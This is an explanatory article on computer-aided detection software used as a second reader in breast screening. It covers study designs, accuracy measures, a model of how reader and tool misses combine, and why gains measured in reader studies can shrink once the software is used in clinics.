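# AI as a second reader in medicine: why performance with clinicians can fall short after deployment

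## What a second-reader tool is and how its effect is measured

A second-reader tool is software that analyses a medical image and shows the result to a clinician only after that clinician has read the image unaided. The clinician then looks again with the software's output in view and makes the decision. The best-known examples analyse mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes take of women without symptoms. Radiologists call this software computer-aided detection, or CAD, and regulators use the term CADe when it marks places on an image without offering a diagnosis.

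For example, a woman might attend breast screening, where a radiographer takes four images, one from above and one from the side for each breast. A radiologist first reads them with the software's output hidden and finds nothing that needs a further test. The radiologist then switches on the display, and three marks, known as prompts, appear. One is on a few specks of calcium that the radiologist had noticed and thought harmless, another is where two blood vessels cross, and the third is on a faint density near the edge of the left breast, which the radiologist had passed over. The radiologist checks each place again on the original images. The specks and the vessels still seem harmless, but the density now looks odd, so the radiologist calls the woman back for more tests. The prompt on the density counts as true if those tests find cancer there and false if they don't.

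The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) described this order of work when it announced its approval of the first CAD product for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000. The approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record gives the product's purpose as "minimizing observational oversights". The machine was simple by present standards. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of software in breast imaging, a laser scanned the film into a digital picture, and two algorithms searched it in parallel, one for groups of at least three bright specks and the other for larger objects with lines radiating from the centre.

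A prompt of this kind marks a location without assessing whether it is cancer, which limits the errors it can correct. The FDA estimated that about half of the cancers missed at screening show signs that the radiologist overlooks, while the other half show signs that look benign. A second look should help most with the overlooked cancers. For the rest, the prompt may only bring the radiologist back to something already seen and dismissed. False prompts are also common. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, another review, gives an average of one to two per case for commercial CAD. Fewer than ten in a thousand women screened have a detectable cancer, so a radiologist dismisses roughly a hundred or more prompts for each one that marks a cancer.

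### Reading scenarios, and two meanings of "second reader"

A reading scenario sets the order in which the clinician and the tool examine a case, and how much of the other's result is available at each step. In second-reader use, the tool's output stays hidden until the radiologist has finished the unaided reading, while in concurrent use it is available from the start. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers had validated most commercial algorithms for one of these two uses. The same software can be used either way, so a radiologist who turns on the prompts even half a minute before finishing the unaided reading has switched from second-reader to concurrent use.

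Gleeson and colleagues also describe AI as a first reader, where the radiologist checks only the software's results. No product in their field was licensed for this use when they wrote, but they worried that younger radiologists on call might still work that way.

Where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, software used as an independent second reader replaces one radiologist's reading. Open Access Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in mammographic screening in Norway* (2024) lists this as an option for screening programmes, along with decision support for the radiologist and triage, in which software alone sorts the examinations into groups.

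"Second reader" can mean a second look by the same person or a substitute for a second person, and writers switch between the two meanings. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, distinguished them, noting proposals for CAD both to complement and to replace one of the two readers. The scoping review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes CAD as a "second pair of eyes" that replaces the second radiologist, but a few lines later describes radiologists reviewing its marks after making their own interpretation, which is a second look by the same person.

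Using AI as a second reader carries different risks from using it to replace a person. If radiologists read as carefully as before, a second look takes time and leads to some unnecessary recalls. Removing a person from the process can also mean missing cancers that only that person would have found.

### Single and double reading

What a tool adds depends on who would have read the mammogram without it. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each examination. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) explains that the European standard is double reading, with a third reader, the arbiter, settling disagreements. In some programmes, the two readers instead discuss the case and reach a consensus. Calling back every woman whom either reader flagged would find more cancers, but it would also call back more healthy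 women, so programmes settle disagreements first.

Double reading detects modestly more cancers than single reading. In the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), pooled results from three studies with about 252,000 participants show that double reading detected 83% of cancers and single reading 75%, a difference of roughly one cancer per thousand women screened. The confidence intervals overlap, and all three studies used film, which most European programmes have since abandoned. The effect on false alarms is even less certain. The same three studies suggested slightly fewer with double reading, while a partly different set of four suggested slightly more.

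Two human readers are not always independent either. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, the second reader can look up the first reader's opinion. Across 83,265 examinations, the service recalled 4.4% of women and found 8.6 cancers per thousand. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The records could not show who had looked up the first opinion, but the pattern suggests that some second readers partly deferred to the first. A tool that replaces the second reader in such a service is therefore compared with two opinions that are not fully independent.

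Whether a tool looks good can depend on the control arm, the reading condition it is compared against. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports a Dutch test in which 12 radiologists read 300 chest X-rays for lung nodules. On average, they found 64% of the nodules when reading alone and 67.8% with CAD software, while two readers combined found 73.1%. The software would be an improvement for a hospital with one reader per image, but a hospital with two would miss more nodules if it replaced one reader with the software.

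European guidelines make a similar distinction. As of July 2026, the European Commission guidelines suggest adding AI support to double reading but suggest against replacing two readers with one AI-supported reader. The evidence for both recommendations is of very low certainty. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new Italian guidelines go further and would let software select which mammograms get one human reader and which get two, though they also advise against replacing the second reader with software.

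### The measures of accuracy

The table uses invented counts to illustrate what the usual measures capture. Suppose a radiologist reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and rates the suspicion of cancer in each as none, slight, moderate or high. The clinic must then choose how much suspicion is enough to call a woman back. Each row shows one possible choice.

| Lowest rating that leads to recall | Women with cancer recalled (of 100) | Women without cancer recalled (of 9,900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
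|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 100 | 50% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 80 | 520 | 80% | 94.7% | 6.0% |
| Slight | 90 | 2,000 | 90% | 79.8% | 20.9% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist calls back. In the row for recall at moderate suspicion, it is 80 out of 100. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not call back, which is 9,380 out of 9,900. The recall rate is the share of all women called back, which is 600 out of 10,000. A clinic can work out its recall rate the same week, but it can't work out its sensitivity until the missed cancers come to light. Many of these are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

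The radiologist's ratings are identical in all three rows, but sensitivity ranges from 50% to 90% because the willingness to recall patients differs. A tool that only made radiologists more willing to recall patients would also raise sensitivity, without helping them tell cancer from healthy tissue.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) area guards against that mistake. The analyst plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women recalled (one minus specificity) for every cut-off, then joins the points into a curve that runs from recalling nobody to recalling everybody. The area under the curve is 0.92 for the counts above. This means that if one woman with cancer and one without are picked at random, the chance that the woman with cancer has the higher rating is 0.92, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an area of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

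The ROC area has a weakness too, because it includes cut-offs that no clinic would use. In this example, more than four-fifths of the area lies beyond the bottom row of the table, where the clinic would be recalling over a fifth of its healthy women. A clinic therefore can't tell from a larger area how many more women it will recall. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance to manufacturers on testing CAD with clinicians, recommends an ROC measure as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity beside it. The agency wants sensitivity and specificity to come from explicit decisions to recall or not, rather than from ratings on a scale, which are not yet decisions.

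### The tool, the clinician with the tool, and the clinic

All these measures can describe the software alone, clinicians using it, or a service that has adopted it. A good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others.

Standalone performance is the accuracy of the software with no clinician involved. The tester compares the software's marks with the known locations of disease and counts hits and false alarms. Even this figure varies from one setting to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, puts the average standalone ROC area at about 0.89, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

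Standalone accuracy also doesn't show which cancers the software marks. If the software marks 90 cancers in 100 and the radiologist already finds those same 90, it adds nothing. Software that marks only 30 could add a good deal if those 30 include most of the cancers the radiologist overlooks and the radiologist acts on the prompts. The FDA notes in a companion guidance, also from 2022, that two devices with similar standalone sensitivity and false-positive rates may mark different structures, and that clinicians may therefore perform differently with them.

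The usual way to measure how clinicians perform with the tool is a reader study, in which several clinicians read the same collected cases with and without the software, and their answers don't affect any patient's care. The study measures the tool together with a particular way of using it. The FDA lists factors that can change the result even if the algorithm stays the same, including when the marks appear during the reading, what they look like, how many there are, and whether the user knows which abnormalities the device is designed to mark.

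A tool's effect in a clinic is separate from its effect in a reader study. The FDA acknowledges that the clinical environment is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory, and Gleeson and colleagues warn that performance in research may differ from performance in routine use. In a clinic, nearly every mammogram is normal, the radiologist has a list to finish, and a recall sends a woman for more tests. There may be nobody checking that the radiologist reads each mammogram unaided first. Some radiologists may come to rely on the software and search less carefully where it shows no prompt, a form of automation bias. Reader studies also cannot measure the outcomes that matter most, such as fewer interval cancers and fewer deaths, because these take months or years to appear.

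Mammography CAD is the best-known case of a gap between these levels. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, the FDA approved it in 1998 based on promising results from test sets, and it spread widely once Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for readings that used it. Yet the large studies of routine practice reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* found no significant gain in accuracy.

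## A probability model of the reader and the tool together

A tool can mark most cancers without increasing the number a clinic finds. We can see why by splitting the cancers into those the tool marks and those it doesn't, then counting how many of each the reader misses.

Suppose the tool marks a share *s* of the cancers in a set of mammograms. A radiologist who reads the same set alone misses a share *a* of the cancers that the tool would mark and a share *b* of those that it would not. The radiologist's overall miss rate, which is one minus sensitivity, is

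*s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*

When the radiologist reads with the tool, *s* stays the same, but the other two shares may change to *a′* and *b′*. The miss rate becomes

*s* · *a′* + (1 − *s*) · *b′*

The tool helps if the miss rate with it is lower than the miss rate without it. Rearranging the terms turns this into a break-even condition:

*s* · (*a* − *a′*) > (1 − *s*) · (*b′* − *b*)

The left side is the share of cancers that the radiologist gains through true prompts. The right side is the share that the radiologist loses by doing worse on cancers without a prompt. If the radiologist reads as carefully as before, and never drops a planned recall because the tool left the spot unmarked, then *b′* equals *b* and nothing is lost. Second-reader use is meant to prevent this loss.

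The table works through an invented example with 1,000 cancers, of which the tool marks 800 (*s* = 0.8).

| Reading condition | Miss rate, marked cancers | Miss rate, unmarked cancers | Missed of 800 marked | Missed of 200 unmarked | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.15 | 0.40 | 120 | 80 | 80% |
| With the tool, heeding every true prompt | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 80 | 92% |
| With the tool, heeding some true prompts | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80 | 80 | 84% |
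| The same, but missing more unmarked cancers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80 | 120 | 80% |
| The same, but missing more still | 0.10 | 0.70 | 80 | 140 | 78% |

The gain disappears once *b′* reaches 0.60, and beyond that the tool does harm. Because the tool marks four cancers for each one it leaves unmarked, each one-point drop in the miss rate for marked cancers offsets a four-point rise in the miss rate for unmarked ones. A rise of 20 points is plausible. In a small experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median miss rate on cancers the AI had missed rose from 29% to 61%.

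A British trial provides measured values for every term in the model. Fifty experienced readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts from the R2 ImageChecker and once without. The prompts did not significantly change overall sensitivity or specificity. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) sorts the results by whether the tool had marked the cancer, as it had in 45 of the 60. With prompts, the miss rate fell from 14.0% to 12.4% on marked cancers but rose from 57.1% to 59.4% on the other 15. The overall miss rate fell by half a percentage point, from 24.7% to 24.2%. It would have fallen by 10.5 points if the readers had recalled every marked cancer and done no worse on the rest.

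Neither of those two shifts is statistically significant by itself. The evidence that prompts mattered comes from the cases where a reader's decision changed between the two readings. On marked cancers, 147 decisions improved with the tool and 113 got worse. On unmarked ones, 73 improved and 89 got worse. Chance would produce a contrast this strong about 3% of the time. Many of the changes in both directions probably happened because people are inconsistent when they read the same mammogram twice, which would explain why so many decisions got worse even when the tool had correctly marked the cancer.

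### Blind spots that reader and tool share

True prompts can add at most *s* · *a* to sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers that the tool marks and the reader alone would miss. For a given reader miss rate, this share is smaller when the tool and the reader miss more of the same cancers.

The radiologist in the invented example misses 20% of cancers, and the tool marks 80% of them. If the radiologist's misses were unrelated to the tool's, the radiologist would also miss 20% of the marked cancers, and the possible gain would be 16 percentage points. In the example, the radiologist does better on the marked cancers than on the others, so the possible gain is only 12 points. If the tool marked every cancer the radiologist misses, the possible gain would be 20 points.

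In the British trial, readers and the tool tended to miss the same cancers. Before seeing any prompts, readers missed cancers about four times as often when the tool did not mark them as when it did. Both the reader and the tool missed the cancer in about 14% of readings, compared with about 6% if their failures had been unrelated. The difference of 8 percentage points is the covariance of their failures. Without it, the possible gain in this trial would have been about 18 points instead of 10.5.

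*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) splits the same 60 cancers by difficulty, counting a cancer as difficult if at least half of the unaided readers missed it. The tool marked 82% of the 45 easy cancers but only 27% of the 15 difficult ones. These percentages work out to 41 marked cancers, whereas the paper gives 45 elsewhere. Even if the other four were all difficult cancers, the tool would have marked only about half of the difficult group.

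Developers could make this worse by training software to imitate experts, since it may then be most reliable on the cases experts are least likely to need help with. Alberdi and colleagues thought it worth exploring whether to tune the software instead for the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity doesn't improve. They cautioned that the gain would depend on how far a particular algorithm can be tuned this way.

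### How many false prompts for each useful one

The miss-rate formula covers only women with cancer, but nearly all the prompts a screening radiologist sees are on the mammograms of healthy women. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool places two false prompts per examination, or 2,000 per 1,000 women. With the values from the invented example, the tool marks 4 of the 5 cancers. The radiologist would have missed 15% of those 4, or 0.6 of a cancer. That makes about 3,300 false prompts (2,000 / 0.6) for each prompt that marks a cancer the radiologist would have missed. Someone reading 5,000 examinations a year would dismiss about 10,000 false prompts and see three useful ones.

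In a test set of 1,000 cases, half of them cancers, the same tool and radiologist would produce 2,000 false prompts and 60 useful ones, or about 33 false prompts for each useful one.

Two false prompts per examination is at the upper end of the usual range for older commercial CAD, but newer software can produce more. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* tested an AI tool on mammograms from 124 women with that type of breast cancer and found an average of 3.9 false marks per mammogram. Even a tool with one false prompt for every two examinations would produce more than 800 false prompts for each useful one, because so few women have a cancer that the radiologist would miss.

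Results were similar for breast ultrasound at a realistic cancer rate. *Evaluation of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in Screening Automated Breast Ultrasound* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2022) followed 846 women, five of whom had cancer. The software placed 1,032 marks and flagged three of the five women with cancer. Of all the women it flagged, 0.9% had cancer.

Ratios like these could reduce radiologists' trust in the prompts. Radiologists who have dismissed thousands of prompts may dismiss a true one too, which would keep *a′* close to *a*. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe this as a "cry wolf" effect. It may be strongest when a true prompt appears among several that are obviously false.

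Radiologists may also come to trust the absence of prompts. If the tool marks most healthy mammograms and nearly every cancer, an examination without marks is very likely to be normal. Reading such an examination less thoroughly is a reasonable response to experience, but it raises *b′* when the tool has missed a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues argue against calling this complacency, since people may do it even when they have a low opinion of the tool.

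*b′* can rise even if a missing prompt never leads the radiologist to overrule a first opinion. A radiologist who expects prompts may let a borderline case pass at first and wait to see whether the tool marks it. If it doesn't, the radiologist doesn't call the woman back, but might have done so when working alone.

Readers may develop different habits with a test set than in screening. In the half-cancer set above, one prompt in six lies on a cancer, compared with about one in 500 in screening. Readers in the test therefore have much better reason to take each prompt seriously, so their *a′* may be lower than it would be in a clinic.

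### Finding more cancers by recalling more women

A radiologist can also lower both *a′* and *b′* simply by recalling more women.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how easily this can be mistaken for better detection. In the study, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms that screening had passed as negative, including 31 from women who later developed an interval cancer. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of cancer-free cases they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 recalled more cases overall.

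A standard calculation from signal detection theory helps separate the two effects. It assumes that readers' levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy cases and one, centered higher, for cancers. The distance between the peaks measures how well readers tell the two groups apart, and the recall threshold determines how much of each curve they call positive. For these radiologists, the peaks are 0.50 standard deviations apart without CAD and 0.51 with it, so their ability to tell the groups apart barely changed. If they had worked without CAD and lowered their threshold until they recalled 23.9% of cancer-free cases, their sensitivity under this model would have been about 41.6%.

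The calculation pools 19 people with different thresholds, so it can't rule out a small real improvement. A lower threshold may be worth having if a programme can accept the extra recalls, but the programme wouldn't need to buy software to get it.

The pattern was different in the British trial, where prompts reduced false recalls from 15.5% to 9.7% on the 21 healthy cases in which the tool placed no mark, a statistically significant drop. On the 99 healthy cases with at least one false prompt, false recalls rose slightly, from 18.9% to 20.0%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate was 18.3% without prompts and 18.2% with them. The readers seem to have taken an unmarked mammogram as evidence of health, which spared some healthy women a recall but would put a woman at risk if the tool had missed her cancer.

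### The City University models

The formula with *a′* and *b′* is a version of one that Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi developed at City University London in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). The three researchers came from the field of software reliability, where engineers sometimes run two different programs on the same problem so that one can catch the other's errors. They treated the radiologist and the tool as such a pair.

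The first model followed the procedure that the tool's makers intended. The reader and the tool search the mammogram separately, and the reader then judges every feature that either has found. A cancer is missed only if neither search finds it, or if the reader misjudges it after at least one search has found it. With this model, an analyst could combine the reader's miss rate from unaided reading with the tool's miss rate from a standalone test.

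Strigini and colleagues decided they couldn't rely on it. Readers may not search and judge in separate steps, so it may be impossible to measure search errors and judgment errors separately. Readers may also judge a feature differently depending on whether the tool marked it. And nothing in the workplace forces them to finish their own search before they look at the prompts.

Their second model drops these assumptions. It needs only the tool's miss rate and the reader's miss rates when the tool succeeds and when it fails, whatever the reason for the difference. Its result can also take the form

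*a′* + (1 − *s*) · (*b′* − *a′*)

In this version, even if the tool marked every cancer, the reader would still miss a share *a′* of them unless the reader's behavior also changed.

The model is more useful when it treats different kinds of case separately. Strigini and colleagues give an invented example in which the tool misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the tool marks and 18% of those it doesn't. They miss 40% of the difficult cancers that the tool marks and 90% of those it doesn't. In a trial where a fifth of the cancers are difficult, readers with the tool miss 23.5% overall. In a clinic where a tenth are difficult, the same readers with the same tool miss 18.9%.

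Suppose the developers can cut the tool's misses to a tenth of their current number, but for only one of the two groups. Improving the tool on easy cancers, which make up 90% of the clinic's cases, lowers the clinic's miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%. Improving it on difficult cancers lowers the rate to 17.1%. The developers should therefore focus on difficult cancers, where the prompt makes far more difference.

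However, *b′* − *a′* may not be an effect of the prompts, because it compares different cancers. In the British trial, the gap was 47 points when readers had the prompts, but it was already 43 points when they didn't, because the cancers that the tool missed were harder to begin with. A perfect tool would almost certainly help less than the readings with prompts suggest on their own. Those readings imply that it would halve the miss rate, from 24.2% to 12.4%, but readers would probably still dismiss many of the newly marked cancers. Strigini and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested treating the gap as a measure of how far reader and tool agree, unless finer data could separate the causes.

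An average can also hide opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo and colleagues modelled the trial's results by the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the cancer. With the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on easy cancers, while the six most discriminating readers lost 14.5 points on difficult ones. If this is right, software that helps an average clinic could make one with excellent radiologists do worse. But the second figure comes from six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for skill and difficulty after seeing where the effects were largest. The finding is a reason to look for the same pattern in other data, but it is too weak to settle how skilled readers should use such tools.

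### Which terms each kind of study can measure

No single kind of study supplies all the terms under working conditions.

| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | *s* and the number of false prompts | How readers perform, alone or with the tool |
| Comparison of the tool's marks with earlier unaided readings | *s*, *a* and *b*, and so the largest possible gain | *a′* and *b′* |
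| Reader study that records which cancers the tool marked | All five terms, for the cases and readers in the test | Whether the same values hold in a clinic |
| Experiment with deliberately chosen prompts | *a′* and *b′* for particular kinds of case | How common those cases are in practice |
| Observational study of routine practice | Cancers found and women recalled, with and without the tool | The separate terms, and how far other differences between the groups explain the result |
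| Randomised trial | The net effect against its control arm, once interval cancers have come to light | The separate terms, unless the software also runs unseen on the control arm's images |
| Usage records | How often readers change a decision after seeing prompts | What the same readers would have done without the tool |

A comparison with earlier unaided readings is the easiest to misread because it gives the possible gain, *s* · *a*, which equals the actual gain only if readers act on every true prompt and do no worse on the other cancers. Warren Burhenne and colleagues used this approach in work supporting the FDA's first approval of mammography CAD, and Alberdi and colleagues used that study's figures to calculate a possible gain of about 16 points. A similar method gives a possible gain of 10.5 points for the British trial, about twenty times the gain its readers achieved.

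Reader studies can also get the baseline wrong. In a sequential design, each reader gives an unaided opinion knowing that the prompts will appear a moment later. If that knowledge makes the first reading less careful, the study will overestimate *a* and *b* and count cancers that the reader would have found alone as gains from the tool. A crossover design avoids this problem because readers expect no prompts in the unaided session.

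A recall can also count as a success when the reader has noticed the wrong thing. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues re-examined the forms on which the British trial's readers had marked suspicious areas. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had marked something other than the cancer. The share was similar with and without CAD, so these recalls probably didn't distort the trial's main comparison much. In another study, though, a false prompt in one breast could lead a reader to recall a woman whose cancer was in the other, and the recall would be counted as a success for the tool.

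Splitting the results by type of case lets a clinic adjust them for its own mix of cases, as in the example with easy and difficult cancers. The adjustment works only if readers behave the same way in the clinic as in the study, and they may not. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, who points out that readers miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. Wolfe puts the rate of disease in North American screening at about 0.4%. Even if software took half of the examinations off the radiologists' list without removing any cancers, the rate among the rest would only reach 0.8%. In the British trial, a third of the cases were cancers.

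## Reader studies before approval: control arms and laboratory conditions

Companies usually test CAD software in a reader study before they sell it, because a test in working clinics would need a very large number of patients. The Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which compared digital mammography with film, enrolled 49,528 women. It found only 165 cancers among the 19,897 women with dense breasts, according to *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues, 2019). A reader study can draw that many cancers from an archive and show each one to a dozen radiologists.

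### How a multiple-reader, multiple-case study works

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA recommends a multiple-reader, multiple-case study. In the fully crossed version, every reader reads every case in every condition, typically with and without the software. With 19 readers, 100 cases and two conditions, there are 3,800 readings. The analyst can then compare each reader's results on the same cases with and without the software, so a skilled reader or an easy case doesn't favour either condition.

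Those 3,800 readings carry less information than 3,800 separate patients would, because many readers tend to miss the same faint cancer and a careless reader tends to miss many cancers. The FDA therefore wants confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and among cases, so that they cover what might happen with other readers and other cases.

For each case, a reader can make a clinical decision and then give a rating of suspicion consistent with it, so one study can measure sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve. The company should set its endpoints, success criteria and analysis before the study starts, so that it can't pick the most favorable measure afterwards.

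The FDA also advises companies to test software on cases that its developers didn't use to build it. A company that wants to reuse a test set should keep it from its developers, since software can become tuned to cases it is repeatedly tested on. A company may enrich the set with diseased cases, or with unusually difficult ones, which the FDA calls a stress test. But it shouldn't choose cases according to how the software performs on them. Picking cancers that the software marks would directly inflate *s*, the share of cancers marked.

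The guidance isn't binding, but for the class of device that includes mammography CAD, a regulation requires the company to show through testing that the device improves readers' performance when they use it according to its instructions.

These arrangements were still in place in 2026. In July, the FDA listed the September 2022 version as final. In April, it had refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software, under certain conditions, from 510(k) review, the US route to market for devices substantially equivalent to an existing one. Carey describes the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the FDA had put every submission under one CAD product code on hold, each time partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results, even though many of the companies had already won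 authorisation for a CAD product. The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less accurate, because at screening they often can't tell a true prompt from a false one without a biopsy.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, which is neither draft nor final guidance, on medical devices built with generative AI. The paper discusses evidence for these devices ranging from retrospective tests on real patient data to prospective studies, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

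### The choice of control arm

The FDA considers unaided reading the most relevant control for most CAD software. It also accepts a direct comparison with a predicate, the existing device that the company claims its software is equivalent to. For second-reader software, it lists double reading by two clinicians as another possible control.

Comparing a new product with a predicate shows only whether it is about as good as the older product. If the older product adds little in practice, the new one could match it and also add little.

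Double reading is a harder comparison for the software than unaided reading, as in the Dutch test with chest X-rays. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the Italian study in which sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with software, also simulated double reading. It paired the 19 radiologists in all 171 possible ways and counted a case as positive if either radiologist had called it positive. The pairs found 46.1% of the cancers, 4 points more than single radiologists with CAD, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. They also recalled more of the cancer-free cases, 26.1% compared with 23.9%. Arbitration or consensus would lower the pairs' detection and recall rates.

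### Sequential and crossover designs

When unaided reading is the control, researchers must decide when it takes place. In a sequential design, which suits second-reader software, the reader judges a case unaided, then immediately sees the software's prompts and judges it again. This is quick, and because the two judgements are minutes apart, the reader's day-to-day inconsistency adds little noise to the comparison.

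In a crossover design, each reader sees every case twice, in separate sessions. The researchers divide the cases at random into two groups, A and B. In the first session, the reader sees group A without the software and group B with it, and in the second session the reverse. If readers are more tired or more practised in one session, this affects both conditions equally. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the cases, and says a longer gap may be advisable. Crossover particularly suits concurrent reading, because readers who have the prompts from the start can't also give an unaided opinion on the same case in that session.

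In a sequential study, readers assess each case first without the software and then again with it, so the extra time alone may help them. The FDA raises this as a concern where the reading conditions in the product's labelling differ from those in the study. For instance, if radiologists will use the software from the start to save time, the measured gain may include the benefit of a second look that they won't take. Even where the label requires a second look, the study can't show how much of the gain comes from the software's prompts. A control arm in which readers look again without prompts would show this, and clinics could adopt an unprompted second look without buying the software.

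Readers may also undercall in the unaided reading, letting doubtful cases pass because they expect the software's prompts to follow. The FDA suggests withholding the software's output for a random fraction of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have made their unaided decisions. The withheld cases differ between readers, so every case still gets an aided reading from someone. Because readers can't count on a second chance, they have a reason to take the first decision seriously, though a weaker one if researchers withhold the output for only a few cases. This method doesn't measure undercalling, because readers make every unaided decision without knowing whether prompts will follow. To measure it, researchers need unaided readings from a session in which nobody expects prompts.

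In *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010) analysed two studies in which readers had worked unaided both in a separate session and just before seeing the prompts. In the larger study, 19 readers looked for polyps on CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, in 100 patients. The table gives the results per patient, with 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

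| Measure | Unaided, separate session | Unaided, just before the prompts | With CAD | Change from separate session | Change from just before the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% | +5.5 points (1.5 to 9.7) | +3.4 points (1.5 to 5.4) |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% | −2.5 points (−5.1 to 0.02) | −1.3 points (−2.5 to −0.2) |
| ROC area | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.727 | +0.016 (−0.002 to 0.034) | +0.011 (0.0003 to 0.022) |

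The researchers concluded that the estimated effect of CAD is similar with either design, and that the sequential one may save time and money. The effect does go in the same direction, with sensitivity rising and specificity falling whichever control is used. The two confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap so much that chance could explain the difference between 5.5 and 3.4 points.

But these results don't show that the crossover and sequential designs are interchangeable. The gain in sensitivity is more than a third smaller with the sequential control. To show that such a gap doesn't matter, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and rule out anything larger, which would take more precise data. The second study adds little evidence, since it had only three radiologists reading chest X-rays from 200 patients. Its intervals for the change in sensitivity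 run from −5.5 to 8.8 points with the crossover control and from −1.5 to 3.5 points with the sequential control.

The choice of control can also affect whether a product's gain is statistically significant. In the colonography study, the gain in ROC area was 0.011 with the sequential control and 0.016 with the separate-session control, but only the smaller gain was significant. The sequential estimate is more precise because readers' scores just before and just after the prompts are more closely correlated (0.94) than their scores across sessions (0.71). A company whose main endpoint was the patient-level ROC area would have succeeded only with the sequential control, even though both comparisons used the same aided readings.

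On average, readers showed no sign of undercalling. Just before seeing the prompts, they called slightly more patients positive than they did in the separate session, whether or not the patients had polyps. They may have been more careful because the software was about to check their work, although the study doesn't establish why. Sensitivity varied a little more between readers in the sequential condition, so a few may have undercalled while others did the opposite.

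### How reading in a laboratory differs from reading in a clinic

With either design, readers know that no patient depends on their answers. They may lack information they usually have, such as earlier mammograms for comparison. Readers are also often volunteers. In the Italian study, 19 of the 32 radiologists invited agreed to take part, and those who declined may have read differently or been less interested in software.

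In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine radiologists to reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. All nine were experienced, so unfamiliarity with mammograms doesn't explain the result. If unaided readers perform worse in a laboratory than at work, the software has more mistakes to correct in the laboratory.

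In an experiment at a Boston hospital, radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The added cases raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

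The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer in the clinic. People who seldom find a target become less willing to report one and quicker to stop searching. The false alarm rate fits this pattern because it was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference isn't statistically significant.

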